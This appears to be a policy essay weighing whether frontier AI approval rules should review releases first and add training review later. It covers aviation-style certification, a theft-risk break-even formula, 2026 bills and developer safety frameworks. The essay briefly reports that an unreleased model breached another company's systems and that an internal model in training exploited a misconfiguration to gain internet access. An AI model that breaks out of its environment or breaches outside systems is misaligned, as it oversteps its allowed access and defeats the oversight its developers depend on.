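# Phasing in approval rules for frontier AI, with release review first and training review later

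## Approval rules and the two points where they can apply

Under approval regulation, a firm may not take a certain step, usually selling a product, until a regulator has examined evidence of safety and given permission. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines this way, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does new aircraft designs. Since about 2023, senators, researchers and some heads of AI companies have called for similar regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

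An approval rule could apply to an AI model at two points. Release approval is permission a developer needs before offering a trained model to anyone outside the company. Training approval is permission it needs before beginning a large training run. A law could require both from the start, or only release approval. It could also phase them in, starting with release approval and then adding training approval on a set date or once a stated condition is met.

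The idea of phasing comes from Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for approval regulation of frontier AI. Salvador wrote it as a Harvard undergraduate with funding from the University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory. The design requires approval for both training and release, and a single sentence suggests that the two requirements might be introduced one after the other.

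No such regime exists for frontier models in American federal law, and current policy opposes one. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation" and sets up a voluntary scheme. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the order disclaims any mandatory license or preclearance for developing or releasing models. Both approval points are therefore still proposals.

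### How approval differs from other rules

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as having two parts: a firm must run tests before going further, and a regulator uses the test data to decide whether it may. They call the regulator's power a veto. The two parts reinforce each other. Regulators can dictate how a firm runs its tests because they require particular results before letting it proceed. They also usually want stronger evidence than the firm would have settled for, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Most of the cost of this kind of regulation comes from those experiments, and rather little from the official decision. A firm with more products on the way also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulators who will judge them.

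The definition does not specify which step the veto blocks, and that step can come long before a sale. A drug company, for example, needs the FDA's clearance before it starts each phase of human trials.

Training approval still fits the definition a little awkwardly, because approval regulation normally relies on experiments on a finished product. The FDA has a molecule and laboratory results about it to consider before it lets a company give the molecule to people. But there is no model to test before a training run, so a regulator would have to rely on plans, forecasts and experience with earlier models.

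Several lighter kinds of rule do not include a veto. Registration rules require a developer to tell the government that a model exists, and disclosure rules require it to publish or hand over information about the model. For example, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required developers of some large models to report certain test results to the government, but it gave no official the power to block a release because of them.

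*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity for independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. An outside auditor can find fault at any stage. But unless a law requires a clean audit before the developer can proceed, the developer can carry on while disputing the findings.

Liability rules let developers proceed without permission but make them pay if a court finds that their carelessness caused harm. Salvador doubts that liability would be enough on its own, because plaintiffs would struggle to prove negligence over systems that even their makers understand poorly, and the largest harms could bankrupt the company that owed the damages. He adds that liability does little to encourage new safety techniques, because courts are unlikely to punish a firm for following standard industry practice.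 Carpenter and Ezell note that liability and approval rules operate side by side in many industries, along with other kinds of rule.

These categories overlap. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, treat disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as separate proposals, with approval falling under licensing, but warn that such textbook categories are malleable. The European Union's AI Act, for example, regulates market entry by requiring an assessment against standards before anyone deploys a high-risk system, yet Carpenter and Ezell distinguish it from approval regulation proper, where a regulator decides on the basis of mandatory experiments. Salvador thinks a regulator that can recall a model from the market is effectively an approval regulator, since it controls what stays on sale. He also describes a "soft-touch" gate at which officials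 accept the company's own records as true, and this is close to registration with a waiting period.

Approval differs from the other tools in that the default answer is no. This makes it the most burdensome of them to set up and to comply with. According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short brief on the work of Guha and colleagues, licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear standards for evaluation before release, which would take months if not years to establish.

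### How a developer makes a frontier model

Work on a new model starts with research and design, followed by the main training run. The developer feeds a neural network a huge amount of text, often a sizable fraction of everything useful on the internet, while thousands of chips adjust the network until it predicts that text well. The run typically lasts several months, and in 2024 it used the vast majority of the computation that went into a model.

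The next stage is fine-tuning, in which further rounds of training on narrower material turn a broad but hard-to-control model into, for example, a helpful assistant. This stage also includes reinforcement learning, which scores each answer or completed task and uses the scores to guide the next round of adjustments.

Next the developer tests the model, partly by red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to provoke harmful output. Its staff may already be using the model in their work by then, and this can continue indefinitely without a release. The developer can release the model through a public website, through an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to it, or by publishing its files for anyone to download.

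The files matter because they contain the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A developer can store the weights in what is effectively a single file. Anyone who copies it is in much the same position as if they had trained the model, without paying for the training, which by 2024 cost more than a hundred million dollars for the most capable models. During a long run, the developer also saves checkpoints, which are versions of the model partway through training. The developer can test a checkpoint to see how the run is going, but a thief can also steal one.

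Drug regulators face no close equivalent of this problem because, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, there is little risk that someone will seize an experimental medicine that never reaches the market and put it to other uses. By contrast, little besides cybersecurity and intellectual property law protects an unreleased model from theft. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask, without answering, whether a developer should need approval for some activities before any release. They give three candidates: a large training run, certain changes to a model after the main run, and the operation of a data center that trains and stores regulated models.

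Any such scheme needs a way to pick out the models it covers, and most proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rules apply. *Certified Safe* uses 10^26 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications. The figure comes from Executive Order 14110. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The order also required reports on any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the threshold in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or eleven to twelve days. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer.

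The threshold exempts small projects from the approval rules. Computation correlates with capability, and so with risk, closely enough to be useful, and officials can measure it. It also suits training approval because a developer can state the figure before training starts, when there is nothing yet to test. But it is a proxy, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. When Salvador wrote, no known model had exceeded 10^26 operations, so his process would at first have covered only future models.

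Engineers call the main training run "pretraining" because it comes before fine-tuning. Readers could therefore easily take "pre-training approval" to mean approval of that run, or of whatever follows it, when the writer means permission to begin training at all. Salvador writes "before-training" to avoid this confusion, though he admits the term is less elegant.

### A certification process modeled on aviation

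Salvador takes most of his process from the FAA's certification of new aircraft types, and he imagines a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy running it. A project passes through five phases: ideation, the period before training, training, testing of the finished model, and the period after deployment. The developer needs the regulator's agreement to move from one phase to the next.

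The process begins early in a model's design, when the developer consults the regulator informally and then reports how much computation it plans to use. If the total is below 10^26 operations, the process normally ends there. Because plans at this stage are rough, the regulator could still review a model slightly below the threshold, or a smaller one with an unusual design.

Above the line, the developer applies for a training authorization. For most projects the regulator would convene a board of independent machine-learning experts, its own senior officials and any consultants the board asks for, and this board would rule on the project from then on. The application has five parts:

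- Model details: the developer describes the model's architecture, its training data and the setting in which it plans to deploy the result.
- Training timeline: it states how many operations it will use and how the run will proceed through the main training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- Checkpoint capability estimates: it forecasts how well the model will perform at various points during training, and gives a range of error for each forecast.
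- Safety measures: it explains how it will test checkpoints for dangerous abilities and what precautions it will have in place, with a margin in case the model turns out stronger than expected.
- Site certification and security: it shows that every place where it will train or store the model can withstand the attackers whom a model of that value is likely to attract.

The board then tries to verify all this, and it has broad powers to inspect and demand information. If it is satisfied that the forecasts are reasonable, it authorizes the developer to start. Otherwise, it will probably refuse.

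During the months of training, Salvador has some officials inspect the sites and check that the run matches its description, while the developer tests each checkpoint and compares the results with its forecasts. The board may halt training if the model does unexpectedly well, for example if it has already caught up with the best in the world a third of the way through and looks set to improve a good deal more.

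Other officials meanwhile draft the certification basis, a list of the requirements that the finished model must meet before deployment. The developer drafts a matching plan of experiments. In aviation, these lists are very exact. For example, the power supply for each emergency light must last at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs have extra requirements, and the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft, had 32.

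Nobody has a comparable code for AI. Salvador offers sample requirements, such as a sufficiently low rate of harmful output on a test for bias, but no full list, and he says writing one may be the most threatening challenge to pre-market approval. So although a phased law would start with release approval, that stage is not the easy one.

When training ends, the developer runs the planned experiments. It has to try to draw out the model's worst behavior with the techniques that people in the intended setting could use. It then uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. Officials have full access to the model, including its weights. They repeat a sample of the experiments and may add their own. If some requirement remains unproven, the developer can offer more evidence or ask to deploy the model in a more restricted setting. It can also alter the model, but then it has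 to repeat a large share of the tests.

A developer that succeeds receives a deployment card, which sets out the conditions under which it may deploy the model. Any other deployment is illegal. The card can also impose duties such as emergency shutdown procedures or security at the sites that run the model, and it comes with instructions for the period after release. The developer and the regulator periodically test the model, using the newest methods for bringing out its abilities. The regulator also records harmful incidents and near misses and inspects the developer's sites. If an inspection goes badly, the regulator can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate.

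Salvador counts a model as deployed even if only the developer's trusted employees use it, so his final gate covers in-house use, which a rule about release to outsiders would miss. He treats secret in-house use of an uncertified model as one of the hardest violations to catch.

### One sentence on phasing

Salvador cautions that a real regime would differ from these steps, partly because AI changes so quickly. For example, he writes, a first version might require approval only before a model goes to market, "adding before-training approval later on when models become more salient targets of theft".

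He gives no further argument for the idea. He does not explain how a regulator would tell that models had become more salient targets, who would decide this, or what should happen if a serious theft came first. The idea does not appear in his long chapter on implementation difficulties or in any of his ten recommendations. He also does not say whether "pre-market" approval in this first version would still cover in-house use, as his final gate does.

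In the sentence, he gives theft as the reason for waiting. Someone could defend the same order on other grounds, for instance that a new agency might need practice before it takes on the harder judgments, or that a legislature might accept one review but not two. Those arguments may be good, but he doesn't make them in the sentence, and they would imply a different trigger.

Elsewhere in *Certified Safe*, Salvador argues that any regulation of frontier AI should apply from training, at the latest, until after deployment. Theft becomes possible as soon as training starts, he argues, so regulating only the deployment and use of models is not enough. He makes the same argument in his introduction, where he cites research from the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, indicating that even large investments in security may fail against the most capable states. He presents before-training approval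 as a protection against this danger.

His release review also depends on the earlier training approval. He assumes that the training authorization has already made the model secure, and he wants the regulator to be sure that the model submitted for release is the one whose training it monitored. A first version with release approval alone would lack both safeguards, so it would need substitutes for them or be weaker than the review he designed.

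Salvador treats theft as a reason to postpone training approval in one passage and as a reason to regulate training from the beginning in another, and he does not explain how the two fit together. Two readings would reconcile them, though he adopts neither. "More salient" may mean only that theft, while possible from the first day of training, is unlikely until models are valuable enough to attract a serious attacker. Or the rules that apply during training need not be approval rules, since a law could require good security throughout a run without requiring anyone to get permission to start it.

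There are three positions on what a law should do. Supporters of phasing would start with release review and add training review when a trigger occurs, such as a greater risk of theft. Supporters of early review would require approval for both training and release from the start, because thieves can steal a model before its release and a developer can do harm with it in that time. Opponents of training approval would never require approval for training, and would leave the risks to release review or other kinds of rule.

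## The case for reviewing releases first and training later

Salvador's sentence on phasing contains a conclusion and one reason for it, so anyone who wants to defend the idea has to build most of the argument. A strong version goes like this:

1. A regulator can test a finished model, but it cannot test one that a developer only plans to train.
2. A new regulator learns its job by making a few concrete decisions.
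3. Training approval burdens research in a way that release approval does not.
4. The particular benefit of training approval is protection against theft, and this benefit grows with the value of the weights.
5. A law should therefore add training approval once that benefit exceeds its cost.

Salvador writes in *Certified Safe* that more capable models are more valuable and so more likely to attract thieves, and he presents training approval as a defense against them. The link between value and theft is the only step in the list that he states himself. The rest is a reconstruction. His report contains material relevant to each step, though some of it counts against the argument.

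### Testing, learning and the burden on research

Salvador warns that models have sometimes gained abilities suddenly, and concedes in a footnote that a method he recommends for forecasting performance may miss such jumps. An official who decides on a training plan could therefore block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

A regulator's mistakes are harder to correct when it reviews training than when it reviews releases. After a wrongly refused release, the developer still has the model and can run more experiments and apply again. But if the regulator wrongly refuses a training run, nobody makes the model, so nobody finds out that the refusal was a mistake.

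This part of the argument is weaker for theft. Inspectors can examine a data center's locks, networks and staff access before training begins, without a model to test. They would still need some forecast, because Salvador ties a site's security to the capabilities the developer expects, but a rough one might be enough.

One argument for reviewing releases first is that it would help a new agency learn what to require. Aviation and drug regulators have had decades to find out which tests are useful, but an AI regulator would begin with no settled list of requirements. Salvador expects few models to exceed the compute threshold, so officials could give each application close attention. Each decision would leave a record of the tests they asked for and how the model behaved after release.

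The agency could use the same years to find out how well developers forecast their models' capabilities. Salvador recommends that any regime for frontier AI consider having developers estimate a model's capabilities at checkpoints. Under a law that required approval only for release, a developer could file those estimates before training and start without waiting for an answer. Officials would later compare the estimates with the finished model. After several models, they would have a fair idea of whether forecasts were good enough to justify refusing permission to train.

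Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, make a related argument about how specific requirements should be. A principle might state only that AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might prescribe a particular test. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles suit a regulator that does not yet know what behavior to require. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend starting with principles, watching closely how developers comply, and building up the regulator's expertise quickly. They think the requirements should probably become rules over time.

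That supports learning before writing detailed rules but does not settle which approval point should come first. The nine safety practices that Schuett and colleagues examine include securing the weights, which matters well before release. From the day it takes effect, a law could impose a broad duty to train models securely, with the exact security standards set later. Such a law would cover every stage of development from the start and phase in the detail of its rules.

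The FDA's power over new drugs grew in stages, as Salvador describes in his introduction. In 1937 a toxic strep medicine killed more than a hundred people. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and strengthened the rules on clinical trials. So a regulator can start with limited powers and gain more. But the expansion took 24 years and a second disaster, which is a reason to doubt that experience with release review would be enough to bring in training review.

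When a regulator refuses a release, the company cannot sell the model, but its researchers can still study it. Refusing or delaying a training run stops the research, and expensive chips may sit idle while officials decide. Training approval would also cover runs that a developer never meant to turn into a product. Salvador does not make this comparison, but he warns that regulation must not slow innovation so much that the United States and its allies lose their lead.

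An early review can also save a developer money. If the developer learns that it will struggle to prove a design safe, it can change the design before paying for the training run. Informal advice, like the early consultation in Salvador's process, might provide the same benefit without a veto over training.

### A break-even rule

The conclusion of the argument amounts to a formula. A law should add training approval when

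(reduction in the probability of theft) × (loss if stolen) > cost of the approval

The reduction in the chance of a theft is the chance without training approval minus the chance with it. If a thief has the same probability r of succeeding each month, the chance of a theft within m months is 1 − (1 − r)^m. The break-even loss is the cost of approval divided by the reduction, and it is the smallest loss from a theft at which training approval is worth its cost.

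Every number in the following example is invented. Suppose that training takes four months and release review takes two, so a thief has six months in which to steal the model before its release. The calculation stops there because release approval can itself impose security from then on. Suppose also that the risk of theft is 1% a month without training approval and 0.25% a month with it. Over the six months, the chances are:

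- Without training approval: 1 − 0.99^6 = 5.9%
- With training approval: 1 − 0.9975^6 = 1.5%

The reduction is about 4.4 percentage points. If the approval costs $200 million, including paperwork, delay and extra security, the break-even loss is $200 million / 0.0436, or about $4.6 billion. The table shows how the result changes when one part of the example is changed at a time.

| Change to the example | Reduction in theft risk (percentage points) | Break-even loss |
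|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.4 | $4.6 billion |
| Approval costs $100 million | 4.4 | $2.3 billion |
| Approval costs $1 billion | 4.4 | $22.9 billion |
| Monthly risk is 2%, cut to 0.5% | 8.5 | $2.4 billion |
| Monthly risk is 0.1%, cut to 0.025% | 0.4 | $44.6 billion |
| Approval cuts the monthly risk only to 0.75% | 1.4 | $13.9 billion |
| Thieves have three months | 2.2 | $9.0 billion |
| Thieves have twelve months | 8.4 | $2.4 billion |

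The break-even loss is proportional to the cost of approval, so making approval cheaper would make it worthwhile sooner. Salvador suggests that a regulator could reduce this cost by certifying a data center in advance for models up to a certain security level, so that it would not have to inspect the site again for every run.

The three-month row matters because a model may be worth little to a thief early in its training. If only the last month's checkpoints are worth stealing, the model is effectively exposed for that month plus the two months of review. The twelve-month row is closer to the situation of a developer that uses a model in-house for half a year before applying to release it.

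The result also depends heavily on how much of the risk approval removes. The break-even loss triples if approval removes only a quarter of the risk, and no loss is large enough to justify approval if it removes none.

"Loss" here means the damage to everyone, which may be much more than the developer's own loss. Salvador expected a single training run to cost $1 billion by 2027 if trends held. That is well below the break-even figure in the example, and a theft would not wipe out the investment, since the developer would keep its own copy. The case for training approval therefore depends mostly on the damage a thief might cause with the model, such as by mounting cyberattacks or giving it to an army, and that damage has no established price.

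A model's value affects the formula twice, because a more valuable model attracts more attempts and also does more damage if one succeeds. For the break-even model in the example, training approval has a benefit and a cost of $200 million each. If doubling a model's value doubles both the monthly risk and the loss, the benefit would be about $51 million for a model half as valuable and about $775 million for one twice as valuable.

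Salvador reports that investment in frontier training was doubling every nine months. If the value of models grew at the same pace, only eighteen months would separate a model for which approval costs four times its benefit from one for which the benefit is nearly four times the cost. The formula supports waiting while models are of little interest to thieves, but it also means a legislature would have little time to notice when the wait should end.

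The formula leaves out other benefits that Salvador expects from early regulation, such as less evasion of the rules and protection against dangerous model behavior during training. Counting these benefits would lower the break-even loss.

It also overstates the value of training approval if a cheaper rule could prevent some of the same thefts. Suppose a duty to secure the weights, with no permission required, cut the monthly risk from 1% to 0.5%, and approval cut it further to 0.25%. Approval would then account for only 1.5 percentage points of the reduction. At the same cost of $200 million, the break-even loss would rise to about $13.6 billion.

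### What a first stage could look like

Two American proposals from 2026 resemble the release stage of a phased law. The more detailed one is *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way. It proposes mandatory vetting of frontier models, which the law would identify by their capability and amount of training. An independent evaluation would determine whether each model was safe to release, and a model that failed would stay off the market. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access to new models before everyone else. Any decision to block or release a model would be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.

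Sexton argues that the government already controls releases but improvises how it does so. On June 12, 2026, it used an export control order to suspend worldwide access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Sexton objects that such decisions are unpredictable and may depend on a developer's relationship with the White House.

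He suggests two candidates to do the vetting. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Department of Commerce office that tests models developers submit voluntarily. It would have easy access to classified information, but it might be slow, and a president could interfere with its decisions. The other is licensed private auditors, known as independent verification organizations. They would be further from politics, but the developers they audit would pay them, and they might come to approve models without real scrutiny.

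Either way, Sexton thinks CAISI needs at least $100 million a year. He considers its $15 million budget too little to assess models reliably. Others, including the America First Policy Institute in a March 2026 paper by Salvador and Yusuf Mahmood, had already called for the larger sum. The shortage gives some support to phasing, since an agency that cannot yet review every frontier release would struggle to review training plans as well.

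Sexton proposes no second stage. He wants evaluations to continue throughout development and after release, but a developer would not need permission to start training.

The other proposal is a bill that three Senate negotiators were drafting in September. They were John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported the bill's terms for Reuters, citing unnamed aides and others close to the talks. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge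 the decision in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof of reasonable precautions.

This may be weaker than release approval, because a developer might be free to release a model unless officials stepped in. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would have. The reported terms do not include a second stage for training.

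Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on the bill were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz told them that the committee could not take up a bill until the session after the November election. In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, and the Cruz and Klobuchar draft was not one of them.

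Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to the first stage of a phased law. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They don't mention a later stage for training.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government evaluators inside AI companies test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also let CAISI require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into development. CAISI could therefore influence training without approving individual runs. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, quotes Jacobs, one of the sponsors, as saying that the law is "built to adapt as the technology changes".

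The bill does come into force in steps. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most other measures, including release testing, would start after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait given the pace of AI. This phasing differs from Salvador's because it puts emergency powers first and delays release testing.

The third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, is the least prescriptive. Sexton explains that under the July version, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it, and the commerce secretary could then suspend the model, even during development. But the bill would not require anyone to decide, before a model's release, whether to block it.

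### Staged rules that developers wrote for themselves

Two leading developers have already tried staged rules in voluntary policies. One is OpenAI, whose *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical one as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to deploy it. A group of OpenAI's safety leaders reviews the safeguards, and the company's top executives make the final decision.

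Like phasing, the framework starts with obligations at release and adds obligations during development after a finding about the model's abilities. But it brings in protection against theft at its lower threshold, High, whereas Salvador's sentence would leave that protection for the second stage. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the new version, notes that a model at the High level already triggers security controls.

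According to the same analysis, OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical capability. This became a practical problem on August 18, 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

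Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was by then rewriting the framework, most of which dated back to 2023. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. The second stage became relevant sixteen months after the April 2025 version, when OpenAI was still working out what that stage should involve. A legislature that chose phasing could avoid the same problem by writing the training rules in advance, even if they took effect later.

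Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first adopted in September 2023, came closer to a rule about training. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out capability levels and the safety and security measures each level would require. Anthropic also committed to pausing development if it could not put those measures in place in time, so in effect it would have had to stop training until its protections, including those against theft, were good enough.

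In October 2024 Anthropic separated its security requirements from its deployment requirements, so that a new capability could require better protection of the weights without necessarily changing the terms of release. This is another way to stage rules, and it does not delay protection against theft until other requirements are in place.

Anthropic's commitment to pause training did not last. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, is organized around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from April 2, keeps this structure. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old pledge as a binary trigger under which the company would stop training past a certain threshold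 unless it could be certain that its AI would be safe. An executive said it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Supporters of phasing can point to this as evidence that limits on training are especially burdensome, since Anthropic gave up its commitment to stop, which its rivals had not matched. The episode also suggests that a limit on training may last only if it is law. Semafor notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. A law covering every American developer would remove the pressure from domestic rivals, but not from foreign ones.

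## The case for reviewing training from the start

Release review begins when a developer applies for it. If the developer keeps a model for its own work, or a thief copies the weights during the training run, the regulator may have no application to examine. Refusing a release later does nothing about a stolen copy. Supporters of early review therefore want the rules to apply as soon as there is a model that could be stolen or misused.

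Defining release to include in-house use, as Salvador does, would close part of this gap. But it is hard to say when in-house use begins. Staff can try out checkpoints during a training run, and a model in reinforcement learning may already be writing and running code. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, reports that in September one of OpenAI's internal models exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

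Requiring permission to train would provide protection only through the conditions a regulator could attach, such as secure sites, regular tests of checkpoints and prompt reports of incidents. These conditions would bind the developer from the first day of the run.

Besides the risk of theft, *Certified Safe* cites the risk that developers will cheat as a reason for early rules. A firm could falsify its test results, use a model in secret, leave out required safeguards, or deploy a different model from the one officials approved. All of this is harder to catch if officials first see the model when it is finished.

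### How the two approvals support each other

Suppose a developer trains a covered model over four months. The regulator would know about the project from the start under Salvador's full design, but if the law covered only release, the regulator might learn nothing about it until the developer applied to release the model.

Under release review alone, the regulator would not know that a model existed until its developer applied to release it. Training authorizations give the regulator a list of covered models, and it can follow up on each one. If a developer finished a training run in March and had not applied for release by September, an inspector could ask where the weights were and who was using them.

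The list is useful because using a model is easier to hide than training one. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, while a small team can use the finished model on far fewer. A developer could still train in secret, so *Certified Safe* also recommends more research on tracking the use of computing power and better protection for whistleblowers. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill from 2024, combined permits with hardware monitoring, according to a summary reproduced by thezvi in *RTFB*.

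The regulator would also lack an independent record of the model's origin. With checkpoints collected during the run, officials could in principle repeat a short stretch of training between two of them and check for roughly the same result, which would help confirm that the model submitted for release came from the run they had monitored. They could also check whether the training data included the regulator's own test questions, in which case a high score would mean little. A developer could instead hand over its logs at the end, but by then it would know what it wanted them to show and could alter them to match.

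Finally, the regulator would lose months of preparation. In Salvador's process, officials draft the release requirements during training. Take a hypothetical case in which training takes four months, drafting takes three, and the tests and final decision take another two. If officials draft the requirements during training, the model could be ready for release six months after training begins. If they start drafting only when training ends, it would take nine months.

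The extra three months would cost the developer sales and leave the unreleased model exposed to thieves for longer. At the 1% monthly risk of theft in the earlier break-even example, the chance of a theft before release would rise from 5.9% to 8.6%. Officials could avoid the delay by applying a standard list of requirements to every model, but that would work badly for unusual designs.

Some developers would probably give notice voluntarily to save the three months, but those that never planned to release their models would not have that incentive.

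Training review depends on release review in turn. If officials know they will examine the finished model, they can authorize a training run whose outcome they are unsure about. Without that later check, they would have to base the whole decision on forecasts, and would either refuse more harmless projects or approve more dangerous ones. Officials can also use the finished model to check whether the developer was honest in its forecasts. A developer that understated its plans to get a training authorization would risk a refusal at release, after paying for the run.

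### Pressure to approve a model that already exists

A developer that applies to release a model has already paid to train it, so it loses more if the regulator refuses than it would have before training. It will therefore probably press harder for permission, even though in theory money already spent should not affect a decision about what to do next.

Suppose a developer expects to earn V from a model that costs C to train. If the regulator refuses approval before training, the developer loses the expected profit, V − C. If the regulator refuses after training, the developer has already spent C, so it loses the full V. If V is $3 billion and C is $1 billion, the amount at stake rises from $2 billion to $3 billion, and the developer could justify spending 50% more on lawyers, lobbying and appeals. The proportional increase is larger for a project with a thin margin. If V is only $1.2 billion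 and C is still $1 billion, the stake rises sixfold, from $200 million to $1.2 billion.

An official who weighs costs and benefits honestly can also reach a different decision once the training money has been spent. Suppose a model is worth $1.5 billion to its users, costs $1 billion to train and would do an expected $700 million of harm to other people. Training it would leave society $200 million worse off, but a developer that collected most of the $1.5 billion and paid for none of the harm would still go ahead. After the $1 billion is spent, releasing the model brings a net gain of $800 million. The official would be right to refuse the training but also right to approve the release, so release review alone would not stop the project.

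A regulator with fixed safety requirements would avoid this problem, since spending money on a model does not make it safer. But there is no agreed list of requirements for frontier AI, so officials would have to rely on judgment, which leaves developers room to argue.

Early review would not remove the pressure to approve a finished model, and might add to it. In Salvador's process, the same board authorizes the training run and rules on the finished model, so refusing release could look like an admission that it should have stopped the project earlier. The developer would also point out that it had spent its money with the government's permission. A separate panel for each decision might help, but some expertise would be lost.

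Regulators can resist a company that has a finished product to sell. *Certified Safe* gives the example of Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who rejected the application for thalidomide when the drug was already on sale abroad. So sunk costs are a reason to expect more pressure at release, but they do not show that release review would fail.

### Both approvals from the start

Salvador's full process is the most detailed version of early review, but the idea is older. Anderljung and colleagues set out the main options in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They called for safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were building, and ways to make developers follow the standards in both development and deployment. The ways they considered included licensing and giving a supervisory authority enforcement powers.

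Much of the early support for licensing in Congress focused on deployment. *Certified Safe* quotes testimony from 2023 in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed risk assessments before deployment, and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, called for guarantees of security before deployment. A framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that year went somewhat further and would have made licenses conditional on risk management, testing before deployment, reports of harmful incidents and data governance (controls on the data a developer collects and uses).

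This kind of license can belong to a company instead of a particular model. Officials would examine the company's security and safety practices, then let it carry out many runs under the same license. That would cost less than reviewing every run, and the threat of losing the license would give the company a reason to behave well. But officials might not review an unusually risky project before it began. Salvador's training authorization applies to each project, so it provides that check but causes more delay.

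### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, relies mainly on requiring permission to develop advanced AI. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the bill is meant to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control". For its sponsors, then, much of the danger comes from building such systems, and a rule about sales would come too late.

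The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily stop work on other advanced systems. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

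The threshold is a tenth of the one in Salvador's design, and the cluster in the earlier example would reach it in about 28 hours at full speed. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the head of the department could adjust the definition of advanced AI as the technology changed, which could change the threshold.

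Wilkins also reports that companies would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison, and employees could be banned from the industry for 10 years.

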